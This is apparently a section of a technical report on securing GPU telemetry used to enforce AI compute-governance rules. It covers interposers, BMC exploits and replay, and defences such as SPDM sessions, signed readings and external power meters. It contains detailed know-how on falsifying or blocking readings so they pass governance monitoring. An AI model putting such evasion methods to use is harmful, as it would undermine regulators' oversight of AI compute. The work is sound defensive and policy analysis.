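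More and colleagues logged the direct telemetry stream for 6,304 seconds and report a steady 50 readings a second, with no restarts and no backward jumps in the clock. Their count of 295,060 readings is about 6% short of what that rate would produce, so either some readings are missing or the average rate was lower. They ran no attack trials, so they didn't measure a detection rate, and they didn't test a GPU.

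### Substitutes and modified baseboards

The operator could use a substitute device to make an empty slot appear occupied, or disconnect a working GPU from the management bus and have the substitute report that the GPU was idle. Neither requires altering messages in transit, and on a basic bus, either takes little hardware. Microchip, which makes small processors, documents that one device can respond at more than one I2C address. A single chip could therefore stand in for both the GPU and the memory chip that holds its inventory data.

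MCTP gives the BMC a more orderly way to identify connected devices, but the BMC still gets its information from the devices themselves. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) lists the GPU among the devices on a server's MCTP bus and concludes that "bus membership is the only credential" the BMC checks there. That conclusion covers the systems Moore examined, whereas the OCP design would have the controller authenticate the GPU with SPDM. A substitute without the GPU's private key could then pass only by relaying the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere. Moore also found that some BMCs trust the lengths and counts a device supplies when it describes itself, and that a wrong length can overrun the BMC's memory. A malicious device on the bus might therefore take over the BMC as well as feed it false numbers.

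The baseboard is an attractive place to falsify readings because one change can affect eight GPUs. The operator could build an interposer into a modified board, where an inspector would find no loose device or extra cable. In many servers the operator might not need new hardware, because every GPU's readings pass through the baseboard's own management controller. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in that controller on NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper baseboard. A person with administrator rights on the BMC, which the operator normally has, might have been able to become an administrator of the baseboard's controller too, and the entry lists data tampering among the possible results.

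### The BMC and its report

The operator can usually log in to the BMC as its administrator. Some servers don't even require a password, because Moore found that OpenBMC gives full administrator rights to commands sent from the server's main operating system over an internal channel, unless someone has turned on a filter. But an administrator account normally only lets someone read the sensors and change settings. Falsifying the readings inside the BMC requires control of its software, and the main barrier to that is the BMC's check on which firmware it will run.

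This barrier has often been weak. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package common in data centers, and nine working exploits that the company's security researchers wrote for it. More recently, Moore used AI models to analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 security problems, 23 of them critical or high risk. One let an administrator restore an unsigned settings file that added a program to the BMC's startup sequence. The program ran with full privileges, and a reset didn't remove it. Moore still found it harder to replace the firmware itself than to get full privileges on a running BMC.

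A verifier couldn't rule out tampering by having the BMC report its firmware version. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in 2021 in the management controllers of HPE servers. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant simulated a successful upgrade and remained installed.

Even if a BMC reports its readings correctly, they can be altered after they leave it. A Redfish record is ordinary text, so anything that handles it between the BMC and the verifier could edit it. An encrypted web connection protects the record only until it reaches the computer at the other end, which may belong to the operator. A signature from the BMC would protect the record from the BMC to the verifier.

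The operator could also leave readings out. This is hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault, which can also make GPU readings disappear. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes failures at GWDG, a computing center in Göttingen, Germany. Whenever a GPU became detached from its server, some or all of its readings vanished at that moment or just afterward. A verifier that treated every gap as cheating would therefore accuse honest operators, but excusing every gap would let dishonest operators hide what they were doing. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the total length of gaps and inspect any server that exceeded the limit.

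### Changes that leave no trace on the controller's side

A monitor on the BMC's side of the bus can detect a falsification only if the falsification disturbs the traffic there, and several kinds might not. If the operator has altered the sensing circuit or the GPU's firmware, the genuine GPU sends the false number over an untouched link with its normal timing. If an interposer changes a command on its way to the GPU, the altered version appears only on the GPU's side, and the monitor sees the original. More and colleagues expect that a replay synchronized with the host's normal polling could be indistinguishable from genuine traffic on the bus, and that a sufficiently faithful substitute might leave no evidence at any of their digital observation points.

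A reading changed inside the BMC or in its report has already crossed the bus, so a bus monitor can't detect the change either. The monitor would be useful mainly against crude interposers, parallel devices that collide with genuine traffic, and missing hardware. To catch the rest, a verifier would have to examine the readings themselves.

### Readings that have to agree

A GPU's power, temperature, clock speed and fan speed depend on one another. A higher clock speed and a heavier workload raise the power, the power becomes heat, and the server's fans speed up to remove it. If an operator falsifies only one of these readings, the others may be inconsistent with it.

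Abera and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, measured some of these relationships on NVIDIA's V100 and A100 GPUs as they ran language models. They wanted to save energy on cooling and weren't looking for tampering, but their equations show how a consistency check could work. For power they found

power = 138.9 + 50.6u + 0.076(f − 1200) + 0.131u(f − 1200)

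where power is in watts, u is the workload on a scale from 0 to 1, and f is the clock speed in megahertz. At full workload and 1,400 MHz, the equation gives about 231 watts. If an operator scaled the power reading down to 35% of its true value, the controller would receive 81 watts, which is 150 watts too low. The equation's typical error was only 8.4 watts, so the mismatch would be obvious. But the controller would need honest readings of the clock speed and workload, and OpenBMC's polling loop collects neither.

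The loop does collect temperature. Abera and Chen's temperature equation describes how quickly a GPU heats up or cools down. After the temperature has settled, it reduces to

GPU temperature = cooling-air temperature + 17.3 °C + (0.04 °C × power in watts)

The hidden 150 watts would make the GPU 6 °C warmer than the equation predicts from its reported power, about four times the equation's typical error of 1.5 °C. The controller could notice this difference if it had a trustworthy reading of the air temperature, since air that was 6 °C warmer would have the same effect. Understating the power by only 38 watts, about a sixth of the true value, would be harder to detect because it would shift the expected temperature by no more than the typical error. The equation's coefficients would differ for other GPUs and cooling systems, so someone would have to measure them for each type of server.

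The timing of the readings offers another check. In the same equation, a GPU's temperature moves about 63% of the way to its new level in the 25 seconds after a jump in power. The temperature record should therefore look like a smoothed, delayed copy of the power record. An operator who replayed yesterday's power readings but left today's temperatures alone would break that match.

Fan speed, which Abera and Chen's GPU model leaves out, creates a practical problem for the operator. In many servers, the BMC sets the fans according to the temperatures it receives. If those temperatures are falsely low, the fans run too slowly and the GPU actually gets hotter, until its own protective circuits slow it down or shut it off. If the operator falsifies only the power reading, the fans run faster than 81 watts would seem to require. The operator could avoid this by controlling the fans separately,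 but an inspector might find that modification too.

Genuine readings don't agree perfectly, so a controller with tight limits would raise many false alarms. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes power sensors that lag behind changes in the load, and several that smooth their readings by default. The relationship between power and work is even looser. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 doing one kind of calculation in a common 16-bit number format, and the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mostly because of the numbers the GPU was multiplying. With no program running, the card drew as little as 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work.

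The greater weakness is that an operator can falsify most of these readings from one place. An interposer can change the GPU's power, temperature and energy readings, and altered firmware can change the clock and utilization readings too. With either, an operator could calculate consistent false values from equations like Abera and Chen's, or replay a complete record from a permitted job, so checking a GPU's readings against one another mainly catches operators who change one reading and leave the rest.

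Comparing the GPU readings with those from sensors elsewhere in the server, such as power-supply and air sensors, is harder for the operator to fool because those readings reach the BMC by other routes. In the earlier energy-cap example, the false readings hid 3,640 watts of heat. If half a cubic meter of air flowed through the server every second, that heat would make the outgoing air about 6 °C warmer than the GPUs' reported power could explain. To hide the difference, the operator would also have to falsify the air sensor readings or the fan speeds.

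### Whether anyone has done this to a GPU

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated an attack on a GPU's sideband link. The closest work is the Intel validation project by Choudhary and colleagues. Their early tests with artificial messages uncovered faults in how the firmware handled errors and misaligned packets, and Intel fixed these faults before production. The team's bus instrument, which stood in for the BMC, could also act as the responding device, as a substitute GPU would have to. But the team was looking for faults in Intel's own product and did not try to deceive a BMC.

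Related attacks have worked on real computer boards. In *PMFault* (2023), researchers who controlled a Supermicro server's BMC used the board's power-management bus to reach the main processor's voltage regulator, and could then set the voltage too high or too low. *Hello Again* (November 2026) describes a custom interposer on the flash-memory bus of a laptop's mainboard. Building it took considerable effort because the researchers had to cope with electrical limits and high bus speeds and work out how each manufacturer's chips behaved.

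The lack of a GPU demonstration is weak evidence that the link is safe. An operator gains almost nothing by falsifying these readings until someone uses them to enforce rules, and security researchers have had more rewarding targets. An attack on a plain I2C link would probably work much as it could on the SentryBus sensor. An MCTP link over I3C or PCIe would be harder to attack, because it runs far faster than SentryBus's 100-kilohertz bus and an interposer would have to keep track of a longer exchange of messages.

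## The case for authenticating the sideband link

An interposer can pass for a GPU on a plain link because nothing in the GPU's replies depends on a secret. Cryptography prevents this by giving the GPU a key that the interposer doesn't have and making every reply depend on that key. This works even if nobody can trust the wire. When someone transfers money through a bank's website, every router along the way is in an interposer's position, but none of them can change the amount.

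Engineers have already adapted the technique to the buses inside a server, in the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) includes PCIe cards, BMCs and parts attached over I2C among the components SPDM is for, and counterfeit components among the threats. If a GPU and a BMC both used SPDM fully, an interposer between them could no longer alter, invent or repeat a reading, whatever the bus, even if it could evade a timing monitor like SentryBus.

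### From first contact to a secured session

In SPDM, the controller sends requests and the GPU answers them. A complete exchange has six steps:

1. **Versions and capabilities.** The controller and the GPU tell each other which SPDM versions, features and algorithms they support, and settle on a common set. Nothing protects these messages yet.
2. **Certificate chain.** The GPU sends a series of certificates, each of which vouches for the next. The manufacturer's root certificate starts the chain, and the last certificate contains the GPU's own public key. The controller needs a trustworthy copy of the root certificate beforehand.
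3. **Challenge.** The controller sends a fresh random number, and the GPU signs it with the private key that matches its certificate. A recording of an earlier answer is useless because it contains a signature on a different number.
4. **Firmware measurements.** The GPU reports which firmware and settings it is running, and signs the report together with another fresh random number.
5. **Key exchange.** The controller and the GPU agree on a shared secret, and the GPU signs its part of the exchange.
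6. **Secured session.** Both sides derive keys from the shared secret and use them to protect every later message.

The key exchange is the least obvious of these, because an interposer sees everything the two sides send. In the classic version, the controller picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, where g is a public value in a special kind of arithmetic. The GPU picks its own secret *b* and sends gᵇ. Each side then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret:

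(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

Both sides now have gᵃᵇ. An interposer that saw only gᵃ and gᵇ can't feasibly calculate it.

The interposer could instead try to set up one shared secret with the controller and another with the GPU, then translate between them. The GPU's signature prevents this because it covers the values that the GPU sent and received. These would differ from the values the controller sent and received, so the controller's check would fail.

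Signatures also let the controller detect tampering with the early messages, which are sent unprotected. If an interposer removed the strongest algorithms from the list of capabilities, the GPU and the controller would have different records of the exchange. The GPU signs its record, so the controller would discover the mismatch.

However, an interposer could make the GPU appear not to support SPDM at all, and the controller would then never request a signature. Cryptography can't prevent this, so the controller must treat any GPU without a secured session as out of compliance, even if it appears to be an older model. Silently falling back to unsecured messages would let the interposer spoof readings as before.

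SPDM can also have the controller prove its identity to the GPU. This matters less for readings than for commands, such as one to lower the GPU's power limit.

### How a session stops alteration and replay

Within a session, each message carries a tag, normally 16 bytes long. The sender calculates the tag from the session key, a message counter and the message's contents. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the result doesn't match. An interposer that changed 700 watts to 245 would need a new tag, and without the key it could only guess, with a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

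The session can also encrypt the message. DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2025) allows sessions to use authentication alone or with encryption, but prohibits encryption alone. Authentication is essential for a governance controller. Encryption would hide the wattage from the interposer, but the operator already has a good idea of how hard its own GPUs are working.

The counter prevents replay. It starts at zero in each direction and increases by one with every message. Both sides combine it with a secret starting value from the key exchange to get a number, called a nonce, that they use for one message only:

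nonce = secret starting value XOR counter

The sender never transmits the nonce itself. DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) defines a version for MCTP in which the sender transmits only the last 16 bits of the 64-bit counter, and each side keeps track of the rest. At one message a second, those 16 bits repeat after about 18 hours. A reply recorded 18 hours earlier might then have the right 16 bits, but its tag would be wrong because the full counter would have advanced.

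A more recent recording still has a correct tag for its counter value, so the controller has to keep a record of the values it has accepted and reject any message that reuses one. The MCTP specification only recommends that the receiver discard such messages, using "should" as DMTF defines it. A governance standard would need to require this check and include a test that controllers perform it.

### Blocking, delay and timing

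A session can't stop an interposer from dropping messages, and DMTF acknowledges that someone with physical access can cause this. DMTF also notes that SPDM protects the MCTP message as a whole, not each packet. Corrupting one packet is therefore enough to destroy a reading. The interposer can also see when messages pass and their approximate length, although encrypted sessions can add random padding to hide the true length.

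Blocking readings is the most useful of these attacks to a dishonest operator, who knows when the GPUs are busy and could block only then. A controller that relied on OpenBMC's stored values could then keep counting a busy GPU as idle.

The controller could avoid this by counting any time without readings as full-power use. In the earlier eight-GPU example, an hour without readings would use up 5.6 of the 50 kWh allowed each day, so blocking them would gain the operator nothing. Using the GPU's energy counter would be more accurate, because the first genuine counter reading after a gap includes the energy used during the gap, unless something has reset the counter. An interposer could falsify this total too on a plain link, but not inside a session.

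Delay is easier to control. The controller's requests also have tags, so the interposer can't forge a request in the controller's session to collect a reading in advance. If the controller matches each reply to its request and discards any that take longer than, say, two seconds, an interposer can make a reading at most about two seconds out of date. That would make no practical difference to a daily energy total.

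### One power reading, sent three ways

An SPDM "measurement" is a record of a component's firmware or configuration, not a power or temperature reading. The term makes it easy to overestimate how much attestation protects.

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows what such a record contains. One entry is a 64-byte hash of a network card's firmware, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the firmware. Other entries are firmware version numbers and a hash of the hardware configuration. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists the same kinds of entries for a chip used to connect GPUs. The Open Compute Project's attestation specification likewise describes attestation as producing information about the ownership and configuration of systems and their components.

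A valid signature on these records is good evidence of which firmware the GPU is running, but it doesn't protect a power reading that the GPU sends separately a minute later. That reading is protected only if the message carrying it is sent inside a secured session or has its own signature.

Suppose a GPU draws 700 watts, and an operator has installed an interposer to make the BMC record 245.

Without authentication, the BMC requests the GPU's power draw and the GPU replies with 700 watts. The interposer changes the reading to 245 watts and recalculates any checksum. The BMC records the false reading and cannot detect the change.

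When the server starts, the BMC asks for the GPU's certificates, sends a challenge and requests its firmware measurements. The interposer passes all of this through unchanged, and every signature is valid because a genuine GPU with approved firmware produced it. The BMC then polls the GPU as usual with ordinary, unprotected messages, and the interposer changes the power reading from 700 to 245 as before. The BMC therefore records a false power reading for a GPU whose identity and firmware it has verified.

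The interposer also passes the key exchange through, because interfering with it would prevent the session from starting. Once the session starts, the GPU sends its 700-watt reading with a tag. If the interposer changes the number, the tag is wrong and the BMC rejects the message. If it sends an old reply, the BMC rejects that too, because of its counter value. The interposer can only let the true reading through or block it.

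| How the GPU sends the reading | Can the interposer change it? | Can the interposer replay an old one? | Can the interposer block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain, after successful attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inside a secured session | No | No, if the BMC rejects repeated counter values | Yes |

Attestation does prevent some other attacks in the second case. A substitute device with no genuine GPU behind it would fail the challenge, and altered firmware should produce the wrong hash. But repeating the attestation every minute wouldn't help against an interposer, which would pass each challenge through to the GPU and keep changing the readings in between.

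Existing standards allow readings to be sent inside a session. DMTF's MCTP specification lets a session carry any type of MCTP message except another secured message. This includes PLDM sensor readings and the vendor-defined messages that NVIDIA uses. The GPU and the BMC could wrap their existing messages in a session without changing the format of the readings.

### Where the session ends

A session protects a reading only between the two devices that have the keys. Once the receiving device checks the tag and removes the protection, it has an ordinary number that it can change. The choice of which devices have the keys matters a great deal, because the operator has possession of all the devices.

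The best arrangement for the sideband link is a session between the GPU chip and the BMC. An MCTP bridge can sit between them without weakening the session, because it doesn't need the keys. But if an intermediate controller reads the GPU's sensors and reports the results itself, the session with the BMC starts at that controller rather than at the GPU.

In the design by Blocker and colleagues, a small management controller handles PLDM communication on a single accelerator card, and a baseboard with several GPUs has its own controller. An authenticated session between either controller and the BMC would defeat an interposer on the wire between them, but it would not stop an interposer between the GPU and the controller or tampering inside the controller.

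A newer draft of this design may make a direct session less common on large baseboards. In the version of *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1* that Leung posted for review, baseboards must offer Redfish and "may additionally" support MCTP for fast readings and attestation. A reviewer questioned in the comments why designers should duplicate the interface without data showing that MCTP performs better. If a baseboard offered only Redfish, a GPU's MCTP session couldn't extend to the server's BMC. The Redfish connection would need its own protection, normally TLS, the protocol that secures websites. A reading would then cross two protected links, and the computer between them could change it.

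The same problem arises if the session ends at the BMC, because the BMC then has to sign its report to the verifier, and the verifier has to trust the BMC's software. Moore found many serious flaws in BMC firmware, so an operator might respond to a perfectly secure session between the GPU and the BMC by attacking the BMC instead.

### Readings signed for the verifier

A GPU could avoid this problem by signing its readings for the verifier directly. The verifier would send a fresh random number to the GPU through the BMC. The GPU would sign a short statement containing that number, its identity, the reading and the time of the reading, then send it back by the same route. Any device along the way could read or block the statement, but none could change it without invalidating the signature, so the verifier wouldn't need to trust the BMC.

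The random number prevents the operator from using a statement that the GPU signed before the verifier asked. The time matters when the statement contains older readings, because the verifier must know when the GPU took each one. The time should come from a clock the operator can't set. A count of seconds since the GPU last started might be enough if the GPU also reported how many times it had restarted.

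Most rules wouldn't require each GPU to sign every reading, which would take 86,400 signatures a day per GPU. For a daily energy cap, the verifier could request each GPU's signed energy total once a day. In the eight-GPU example, those daily totals would reveal the violation, regardless of what happened to the readings in between.

Recognizing training requires more detail, because classifiers like the one by Rahman and Tajdari rely on how readings change from second to second. The GPU could store an hour of power readings, taken once per second, and sign them together. At four bytes each, the 3,600 readings take up 14.4 kilobytes, and the GPU would sign only 24 times a day.

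Poulain and Kaci (2026), two engineers at the security company Secure-IC, propose a format for this kind of evidence in *Attestation of Hardware Components*. It would let a device include physical readings such as power consumption in its signed attestation. Each entry would identify the sensor and give the measurement's type and value. The device could add context such as temperature, voltage, workload and time, so that the verifier could judge whether the value was plausible. Poulain and Kaci point out that the device has to record this context at about the same moment as the reading, because otherwise an attacker could pair a reading with conditions from another time.

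They also follow a measurement from the moment a device triggers it to the moment a device signs it, and identify opportunities for tampering right up to the signature, which protects the number only from then on. The GPU, not the BMC, should therefore sign the readings that a governance controller uses. Even the GPU's signature wouldn't correct a number that was already false when the GPU received it from its sensor.

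The proposal is still far from being a standard. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Parts of it, including the table of context fields, are unfinished, and the March 2026 version expired on October 2.

A GPU maker might be able to use SPDM instead. NVIDIA's measurement lists include plain numbers, such as three-byte firmware versions, alongside the hashes. A manufacturer could probably add the energy total as another entry, which the GPU would sign with the rest. *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) sets out a design for OpenBMC to provide a device's signed measurements to a remote user through Redfish. Redfish lets that user supply the random number, so a verifier could check the GPU's signature without relying on the BMC's check. As of December 2026, no GPU maker appears to have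 announced a signed power or energy reading of this kind.

### Products that support attestation

Commercial products already support attestation over management links. HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* explains that the company's server management controller has used SPDM to authenticate option cards since iLO 6 firmware version 1.10. NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM support in its networking devices, with commands for certificates, challenges and signed measurements. NVIDIA's newer GPUs also support attestation, which Fleet Intelligence relies on.

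Designs for future products generally require authentication. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator to provide certificates, answer challenges, and take and sign fresh measurements each time. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for server platform security firmware, also requires these functions.

A BMC can also get similar information from Caliptra, an open design for a security block that chipmakers can build into their processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* lists the commands that a BMC can send to Caliptra in SPDM messages, typically over I3C. They cover firmware versions, device identity, logs, certificates and, optionally, attestation evidence.

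### Products that protect sensor readings

There is much less evidence that GPUs protect their readings. No public document appears to establish that any production GPU sends its power or temperature inside a secured session on the sideband link.

Blocker and colleagues' specification would let a manufacturer leave the sideband link unauthenticated. It doesn't require the SPDM commands for key exchange or the capability for message authentication. A GPU could therefore meet every SPDM requirement in version 0.5 and still send its power reading unprotected once a second. The requirements could change, since version 1.1 was still an open draft in April 2026. OpenPRoT recommends key exchange but leaves it optional.

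Other projects deal with identity and firmware but not with sensors. Sun's proposal for OpenBMC covers certificates and signed measurements but has no plan for protecting telemetry. The OpenBMC code for NVIDIA GPUs doesn't show whether a session protects its messages at a lower level. Caliptra's command list has nothing for power or temperature, although CHIPS Alliance lists DMTF's secured-message standards among the specifications for Caliptra's SPDM support.

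NVIDIA's position is harder to determine. The commands NVIDIA lists for its networking devices don't include key exchange, but the page is about collecting measurements and doesn't cover GPUs. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the cloud provider, the GPU and its driver use SPDM to set up encrypted communication over PCIe. That session runs between the GPU and software on the main processor, so it doesn't protect what the BMC receives, but it does suggest that the GPU's basic capabilities aren't the main obstacle.

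"Supports SPDM" could mean only that the GPU proves its identity when the server starts, so a verifier that wanted protected readings would have to ask for them specifically.

### Which version of the standard

The standards for secured messages are finished, but not all versions work together. DMTF published version 1.3 of its general specification on October 27, 2025, and version 2.0 three days later. The matching MCTP specification (DSP0276) reached version 2.0 on October 31. Version 2.0 has a new message header that is incompatible with version 1. DMTF made the change partly to support authorization, which lets a device check whether the sender of a command has permission to give it.

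ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), published in February, includes an older version, 1.2, of both secured-message specifications. Regulators or treaty drafters might prefer to cite this edition because it comes from an international standards body. It is probably good enough for protecting readings, since version 1.2 has message authentication, counters and a way to carry other MCTP messages inside a session.

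Products may take a while to support newer versions of the specifications. In June 2026, *Add DSP0277 1.3 AEAD limit support* (jyao1, 2026) proposed adding a feature of DSP0277 version 1.3 to DMTF's open-source SPDM library. The feature lets the two sides agree on how many messages they may protect with one key. The Open Compute Project's requirements also accept GPUs with SPDM 1.1, whereas version 2.0 of secured messages needs SPDM 1.2 or later. A governance rule would have to name a version that both the GPU and the controller support.

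### What it would cost

A secured message over MCTP is about 40 bytes longer than a plain one, mostly because of its 16-byte tag and a longer header. On a slow bus, the extra bytes add a noticeable delay. I2C takes nine clock cycles to send a byte, so at 100 kilohertz, the speed of the SentryBus experiment, they add about 3.6 milliseconds to each message.

OpenBMC's polling loop reads seven quantities from each GPU. If eight GPUs shared one bus and the BMC read everything once a second, the extra data in the requests and replies would come to

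7 readings × 8 GPUs × 2 messages × 40 bytes = 4,480 bytes a second

This would take up about 40% of the bus's time at 100 kilohertz, 10% at 400 kilohertz and 4% at 1 megahertz. On I3C or PCIe, it would hardly matter. On a slow bus, the BMC could put several readings in one message, or protect only the power and energy readings.

Starting a session takes longer because the GPU has to send its certificates. A four-kilobyte chain, a reasonable size today, would take about 0.4 seconds to send at 100 kilohertz. The BMC would normally start a session only when the server started or the previous session ended, so the delay would be tolerable even with eight GPUs.

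The delay will grow as manufacturers adopt signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A P-384 signature, the kind NVIDIA's networking devices use, is 96 bytes. The strongest version of ML-DSA, a US government standard for quantum-resistant signatures, needs 4,627 bytes for a signature and 2,592 for a public key. A chain of four certificates would contain about 29 kilobytes of keys and signatures, which would take 2.6 seconds per GPU to send over the same bus, or 21 seconds for eight. A DMTF workshop agenda includes one talk on quantum-resistant cryptography for SPDM and another on its impact on I2C. Routine readings would be unaffected, because the tags inside a session don't use these signatures.

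The cryptographic calculations should add little delay to each reading. Even a small processor can quickly check a tag on a short message, and a controller that polls once a second has ample time to do so. Signatures take more computation, which is another reason to sign readings in batches.

Managing the keys would probably be more work than sending the extra bytes. The manufacturer has to put a unique private key in every GPU and keep its own signing keys safe for years. The controller needs the correct root certificates and an up-to-date list of certificates the manufacturer has revoked. The GPU and BMC have to set up a new session whenever either one restarts, and the controller has to distinguish these restarts from an operator repeatedly breaking the connection. Manufacturers and cloud companies already do much of this work for attestation, so protecting the readings would take less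 work than building a key management system from scratch.

The most serious drawback concerns GPUs already in data centers. Both the BMC and the GPU must support sessions, so replacing the BMC isn't enough. H100-generation cards offer NVIDIA's older SMBPBI interface, which doesn't use MCTP messages, so DMTF's specification can't protect it. NVIDIA might be able to add sessions to some of these cards with a firmware update, since many already have a private key and the hardware to use it. NVIDIA would have to write the update and the operator would have to install it, but the verifier could then confirm the installation from the GPU's signed firmware measurements.

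If a GPU can't receive such an update, an interposer could spoof its sideband readings for as long as the GPU is in use. This weakens one of the main attractions of a governance controller in the BMC, which is that it could work with existing GPUs. For GPUs that can't be updated, the verifier would need evidence that doesn't come from the GPU.

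## The case for instruments the verifier owns

A verifier could also measure a GPU's electricity use from outside instead of relying on what the GPU reports. All the electricity a GPU uses reaches it through conductors, and a technician can clamp an instrument around a supply cable without cutting it. If the instrument signs its own readings, an operator can't change them by controlling the GPU's firmware, the sideband link and the BMC, because the readings don't depend on any of these.

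Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that a better classifier can't make up for forged or replayed telemetry. To deceive an outside probe, the operator has to change what the GPU does, which usually slows the work down. A probe can also monitor older GPUs that will never support secured sessions.

All this assumes the operator can't tamper with the instrument or power the GPU by another route. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a probe would need physical access to the hardware, protection against tampering, and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

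### Comparing reported with metered power

The simplest use of an outside meter is to check the GPUs' own reports. In the earlier eight-GPU example, the operator scales every reading down to 35%, so the BMC's total is 1,960 watts. A meter on the GPUs' supply shows 5,600 watts, and no honest error could explain a gap that large.

A small lie is harder to catch. If the operator scales the readings down by only 3%, the GPUs report 5,432 watts, which is 168 watts too low. The verifier has to allow for honest errors in the GPUs' built-in sensors, and *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) gives that margin as 5% for steady loads on an H100. Here that is 280 watts, so the verifier couldn't tell the lie from a sensor error. But under the cap of 50 kilowatt-hours a day, the operator would gain only about 1.5 kilowatt-hours,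 or 17 minutes at full power.

The GPU's sensor limits the accuracy of this comparison much more than the meter does. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that utility billing meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%, so even the least accurate would be wrong by at most 28 watts in 5,600. To enforce an energy cap, the verifier could therefore ignore the GPUs' reports and add up the meter's readings. The comparison would still be useful for deciding whether to believe the rest of the telemetry.

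### What else a server's meter measures

Metering the GPUs alone may be impractical. In most eight-GPU servers, the GPUs are modules on a shared baseboard and don't have separate supply cables. The easiest place for a meter is the server's power inlet, where it also measures the processors, memory, fans, network cards and losses in the power supplies.

Parshall gives the rating of a DGX H100 as 10.2 kilowatts and the highest measured draw of such a server during training as 8.48 kilowatts. If its GPUs were drawing 5.6 kilowatts at that moment, the rest of the server was using 2.88. An operator who reported 1.96 kilowatts for the GPUs would have to attribute the other 6.52 to the rest of the server. A lie that large would still be obvious, because the rest of the server would account for only 4.6 kilowatts even if the total draw reached the full 10.2.

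Smaller lies become easier, because the operator controls the other parts too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* describes a server with four H100s whose two processors can draw up to 720 watts, as the study (2026) reports. Fans took about 6% of a server's power on a GPU cluster in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026). Power supplies typically lose around 5% of what they draw, and the loss might vary by one percentage point with load. Applied to a server drawing 8,480 watts, these figures give a rough worst case:

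| Source of uncertainty | Basis | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| The GPUs' own sensors | 5% of 5,600 W | 280 |
| Processors | Anything up to their maximum | 720 |
| Fans | 6% of 8,480 W | 509 |
| Power conversion | 1% of 8,480 W | 85 |
| Total | | 1,594 |

If the verifier knew nothing more about these parts, the operator could understate the GPUs' power by up to about 28%. The real figure should be lower, because a working server's fans and processors always draw some power. Simply adding the uncertainties together is still the right starting point, since a dishonest operator could try to push them all in the same direction.

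Measuring the idle server once and subtracting that baseline doesn't solve the problem. Kocher and colleagues connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and subtracted the power that the GPUs, processors and memory reported. The remainder was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when they loaded the processors and memory heavily. The 158-watt difference is nearly as large as the 3% lie. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) points out that the verifier also can't work out each part's share from the total. The same study predicts that fan power will rise in steps as more fans switch on.

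A change of cooling system could matter even more. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared the same training jobs on two servers with eight H100s each. The liquid-cooled server drew 1 to 1.5 kilowatts less than the air-cooled one, although the two also had different processors. An operator who switched to liquid cooling after the verifier had set a baseline might be able to run the GPUs considerably harder without raising the server's total power draw. The study took its server readings through IPMI, an older management interface that BMCs provide. Those readings were good enough for the experiment, but they couldn't replace a verifier's own meter, because the operator controls the equipment that produces them.

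Comparing changes in power removes some of the uncertainty, since any part with a steady draw cancels out. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), starting a job raised a server's total power by 349 watts and the GPU's reported power by 270 watts. The remaining 80 watts or so went to parts that the GPU's sensor doesn't cover.

Unexpected power use elsewhere in the server can be evidence too. Rahman and Tajdari logged a workstation's power with a smart plug while testing their disguises for training. With ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the plug showed 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. Four of the disguises kept the main processor busy, and the difference rose to between 180 and 230 watts. The GPU's telemetry did not show this extra power use, so Rahman and Tajdari recommend combining the telemetry with a meter on the server or rack.

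### A probe that recognizes training

A fast enough instrument can also show what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply cables of an NVIDIA H200 card. They recorded the current 10 million times a second in five-second traces. The 930 ordinary traces cover 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training. They also cover 25 other conditions, including sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

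The classifier uses 30 statistics about the signal's shape, such as how much of its power falls in each frequency band. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right about 55% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to training, inference and other work, was 0.955 out of 1.

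Training is recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's parameters. The GPU's memory speed limits this step, so the current drops briefly and its pattern changes. Inference has no such step. Nearly all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256. A cheaper instrument might therefore do nearly as well.

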